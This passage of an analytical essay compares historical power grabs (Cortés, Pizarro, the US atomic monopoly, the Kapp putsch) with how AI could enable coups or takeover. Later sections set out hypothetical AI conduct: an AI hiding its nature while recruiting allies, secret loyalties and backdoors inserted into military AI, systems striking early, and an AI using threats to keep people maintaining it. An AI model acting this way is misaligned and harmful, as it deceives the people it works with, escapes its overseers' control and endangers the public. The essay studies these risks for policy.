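Here *N* is the number of soldiers and *q* is how effective each one is. A force outnumbered 100 to one needs soldiers 10,000 times as effective to draw. But if each side has 100,000 soldiers, a 10 percent advantage in effectiveness is enough to win, and the winner has about 30,000 soldiers left when the loser has none. The model exaggerates the importance of numbers in hand-to-hand fighting, where only a few people can reach the enemy at once. Even there, a force outnumbered 100 to one would need soldiers about 100 times as effective.

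The role of allies is therefore evidence that a small force cannot win by skill alone, but also that a skilled newcomer can recruit what it lacks. Recruiting depended on local conditions. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, was already at war with the Aztecs. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes the search for native allies as a routine part of Spanish campaigns. Restall thinks an Inca siege of Cuzco in 1536 would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces there without their Andean allies, who grew in number from fewer than 1,000 to more than 4,000.

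Those allies did not know how the conquest would end. Spain later broke its treaties and imposed its rule on most of them, although Tlaxcala kept some privileges. People an AI system tried to recruit today would have read many warnings about AI takeover, and might demand safeguards before helping. But a faction losing a war might accept the risk, as might people who did not know that their adviser was an AI system with its own aims.

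The commanders themselves soon lost much of their power. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico away from Cortés and sent a viceroy in 1535. Pizarro's Spanish rivals murdered him in 1541. The Portuguese king replaced Albuquerque in 1515. Spain and Portugal kept the conquests because they could appoint officials, send settlers and command their subjects' loyalty. Like EMI, the commanders had won something valuable that others were better equipped to keep.

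### The American atomic monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This was a greater technological lead than any of the three commanders had, and the United States also had the world's largest economy. Battle (2026) nevertheless argues in *Atomic Cowboys* that American atomic power was largely a "paper tiger" until 1950. The table compares what military planners wanted with what they had. The estimate of 400 bombs comes from American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), the year-end stockpile from official figures, and the rest from Battle.

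| | What planners wanted or assumed | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs | About 400 needed in a war; at least 100 assumed in a 1947 plan | 13 at the end of 1947; about 50 in June 1948 |
| Bombers | Enough to fly from every planned base | 22 that could carry atomic bombs in 1947 |
| Range | Access to targets deep inside the Soviet Union | Some crews would have had to fly one-way missions |
| Intelligence | A list of 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union | Files that were outdated and often wrong |
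| Money | A military budget of $29 billion for 1950 | A proposal from President Truman for $14.24 billion |

Organization was poor too. A civilian agency kept the bombs, and the new Strategic Air Command, which was supposed to drop them, had no access to them. Until late 1947 the agency told planners so little that they did not know what the weapons could do or how many existed. According to American Diplomacy, someone who was present when Truman learned the true size of the stockpile that year recalled that he "looked grim and gray".

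The American atomic monopoly seems to have brought few concessions from the Soviet Union. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the Soviets did not stop stalling. Their conference ended without an agreement. Over the next few years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain, but the first groups to arrive could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal kept the city supplied.

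The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, where fewer than 20 Western divisions faced 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European ones. This effect is hard to test, because American officials concluded in 1948 that the Soviet Union was not actively seeking a war. Much of the great influence the United States gained in Western Europe during these years came from loans, trade and alliances.

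American leaders could have tried to use the bomb to stop the Soviet atomic program. A participant in Grace's discussion suggested that the United States might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States had about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Even if every one had reached its target, that was an eighth of the number its planners thought necessary.

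Leaders were also unwilling to start such a war. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that several senior officers called for a preventive attack, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, said there weren't "enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets" after such a war. Truman had kept the military budget low partly because he feared that rearming would provoke the Soviet Union.

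Pimpale's definition of a decisive advantage therefore requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop one's own. The same weapon could then give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group that does not care who dies, but not to a democracy. American restraint is weak evidence about how an AI system would behave, since a system might not share Truman's fears or need voters' approval.

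American production eventually caught up with the plans. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, the stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. By then the Soviet Union had thousands of its own and could retaliate. The United States had few bombs when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb, a small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so. Physicists designed the weapon, but they did not command the bombers or control the uranium. A group of AI researchers would be in a similar position if their government took over their work, unless the system they had built obeyed only them.

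### Money and organization in military innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz studied why some countries gain more than others from a new way of fighting. His "adoption-capacity theory" emphasizes two requirements. The first is money, which matters most when the equipment is expensive and has no civilian use. The second is "organizational capital", an armed force's ability to change its training, command structure and careers.

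Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organizational change. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan were ahead in carrier warfare by the Second World War. Britain was short of money between the wars, and its air force controlled the navy's aircraft for much of that time. Many naval officers also still saw the battleship as the main weapon and aircraft as its scouts.

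Innovations that cost little but require an organization to change a great deal can favor young groups over rich, established ones, which have more habits and careers to protect. Horowitz expects new techniques that are both expensive and disruptive to spread slowly, giving the first successful adopter a longer lead.

Strategic Air Command's early years fit this theory. General Curtis LeMay took over in October 1948 and replaced its senior officers, mostly with combat veterans he had worked with in the Pacific. Battle writes that the organization still took several years to become as proficient as its later reputation suggests. LeMay had the president's authority, which an outsider with better ideas would have lacked.

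Horowitz's theory rests on a few major innovations, and it is easier to judge how much reorganization each required after some countries have succeeded with it. The theory also assumes that people have to learn the new methods. An AI system that planned missions, trained crews and ran supply lines could provide some of the organizational capital, though its owner would still have to persuade generals to give it those jobs. Rivals could also copy military AI faster than they copied carriers. Horowitz has argued that if military AI closely resembles commercial AI, it will spread more quickly and being first will bring a smaller advantage.

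Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine" that expects the opposite. Its supporters think the first country with superintelligence could use new weapons and an AI-expanded industrial base to neutralize its rivals' defenses cheaply and with little risk. This prediction assumes that AI would solve problems of production and organization as well as design. The atomic monopoly shows how large those problems can be, although humans had to solve them then without AI.

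### Leaders who already control a state or a company

A president may need AI only to replace the people who would refuse an illegal order, and does not have to conquer the country's army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police forces and armies limit a government's power. They can overthrow a government that harms them or the people they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces and surveillance would weaken both checks, and could help a government stop protests before they put any pressure on it.

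A coup can have very few active participants. Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups cites the 60 troops who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These groups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. Inaction by others is therefore one of the main assets a coup needs, and soldiers in established democracies rarely stand aside.

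Suppose a president needs 20 officers to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 percent. If the president replaces 15 of them with copies of one AI system that also has a 90 percent chance of obeying, the chance rises to about 53 percent, because the copies all make the same decision. If the president has secretly tested the system and knows it will obey, the chance is about 59 percent. Real officers watch one another, so one refusal might encourage others. But the example still shows why replacing people with copies of a single system could be dangerous even if the system is no more obedient than they are.

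Forethought describes four ways to gain control of military force through AI:

| Route | What has to be in place first |
|---|---|
| The head of state orders military AI systems to obey him above the law | The army already uses autonomous systems, with unclear rules about whose orders come first |
| Developers give the systems a secret loyalty | The army buys the systems, and its tests miss the hidden loyalty |
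| An attacker hacks the systems | Many autonomous systems share the same weaknesses |
| A leader secretly builds a new force | AI and robots can design and make weapons with almost no human help |

In the first three routes, somebody else has already bought and deployed the weapons, so the skilled party only needs to gain control of them, which could be much cheaper than building an army. The fourth route is the hardest to hide, and it faces the same limits on making robots and factories as any other industrial project.

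Secret loyalties could spread from one generation of AI systems to the next. A company head might tell AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then help build the same loyalty into later models, including those that armies use. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained AI models to hide a goal until a trigger appears. In 2025, however, it judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a major system unnoticed.

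*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns of coups by company insiders with exclusive access to a model. Amadori and colleagues mention "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military order. A single engineer might gain that control by inserting a backdoor.

Taking over a capital is easier than running a country. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and several thousand rebel troops seized government buildings in Berlin. Many senior officials refused to take Kapp's orders, the central bank would not give him money, and a general strike by workers stopped transport and electricity. Without their cooperation, Kapp could not use the ministries he had seized, and his government collapsed after four days.

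AI could help a future coup leader with the problem Kapp faced. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a dictator would no longer depend on other people if AI systems loyal to him performed the main functions of the state. Forethought adds that a government with large revenues from AI might need its citizens less, much as oil can make rulers less dependent on taxpayers. Officials would probably be easier to replace than strikers. An AI system could process tax returns soon after a coup, but driving trains or repairing power lines would require automated equipment or willing workers.

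One reader of Forethought's summary objected that a leader who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it completely and could not easily use people to control it. A system with its own goals might help with the coup and then take over. Forethought acknowledges this possibility and says the human leader's success might be temporary. A careful ruler might therefore keep some human guards and officials, which would preserve some of the dependence on people that AI was supposed to remove.

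Forethought's argument concerns AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, and most of the routes to a coup it describes also require armies or governments to automate important jobs. Governments can still decide how to do that. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Neither measure depends on making AI less capable, and both would mean that a coup still needed other people's cooperation, which Kapp failed to get.

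### Destroying, ruling and surviving

Conquerors usually want to keep what they conquer, but an AI system or its user might want something else. The assets each needs depend heavily on the goal.

| Goal | Needed beforehand | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | A means of causing harm, access to it, and enough secrecy | Nothing |
| Lasting rule | Enough force, and inaction by those who could resist | People or machines that carry out orders, revenue, and control over rivals |
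| An AI system's survival without people | Energy, robots and spare hardware | Mines, factories and repairs that keep the machines running |

Mass harm is the goal that a single skill comes closest to achieving. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, sets the threshold for a major strategic advantage at a risk of ten million or more deaths along with serious damage worldwide. A system could reach this threshold without the ability to hold territory. It might still need laboratories, weapons or human helpers, and defenders could block its access to them, but it would not need to keep them for long.

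Competition could also make a system act before it was ready to rule. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 40 percent chance in a year, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will strike first. Waiting then gives it only an 8 percent chance. Sotala describes a scenario in which several such systems attack early, knowing that they will probably fail, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In that case narrow superiority does great harm without becoming broad power. Sotala adds that the disaster could weaken institutions and make the next system harder to control.

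Killing everyone is much harder than killing ten million people. In 2025, the research organization RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarized the results in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

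The researchers concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If 4,000 were enough, an attacker would have to leave fewer than one person in two million alive, even counting people who had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but secretly making huge amounts of much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle leave nowhere habitable.

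Vermeer lists four things an AI system would have to do to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people after society collapsed so that it could act against the survivors. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, concludes that extinction would not be plausible in these scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it, and that even then they would face major constraints. It also notes that an attacker might combine several methods.

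RAND's standard is much stricter than Sotala's. A nuclear war that killed billions of people would not count as extinction in the RAND study, but it would far exceed Sotala's threshold. The study's findings are therefore reassuring about extinction but provide little evidence of how easily AI could cause a lesser catastrophe. The study also examined only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not how likely it was to try.

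The last item on Vermeer's list is a strong practical limit on any system's ability to outlive humanity. Data centers need electricity, cooling and new parts, and people do nearly all of the repairs. If a tenth of a system's working chips failed each year and were not replaced, about 35 percent would be left after ten years and about 4 percent after 30. A system could last longer by keeping most of its chips switched off as spares, but it would eventually need to make more, which would require much of today's chip industry and the mines and power stations that supply it.

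A system with a goal of surviving would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until robots could do this work. That reason weakens as robot production grows, and it does not apply to a system that pursues only a short-term result or overestimates its ability to manage without people. A system could also use persuasion or threats to make people maintain it, but it would then depend on their continued cooperation, as human rulers do.
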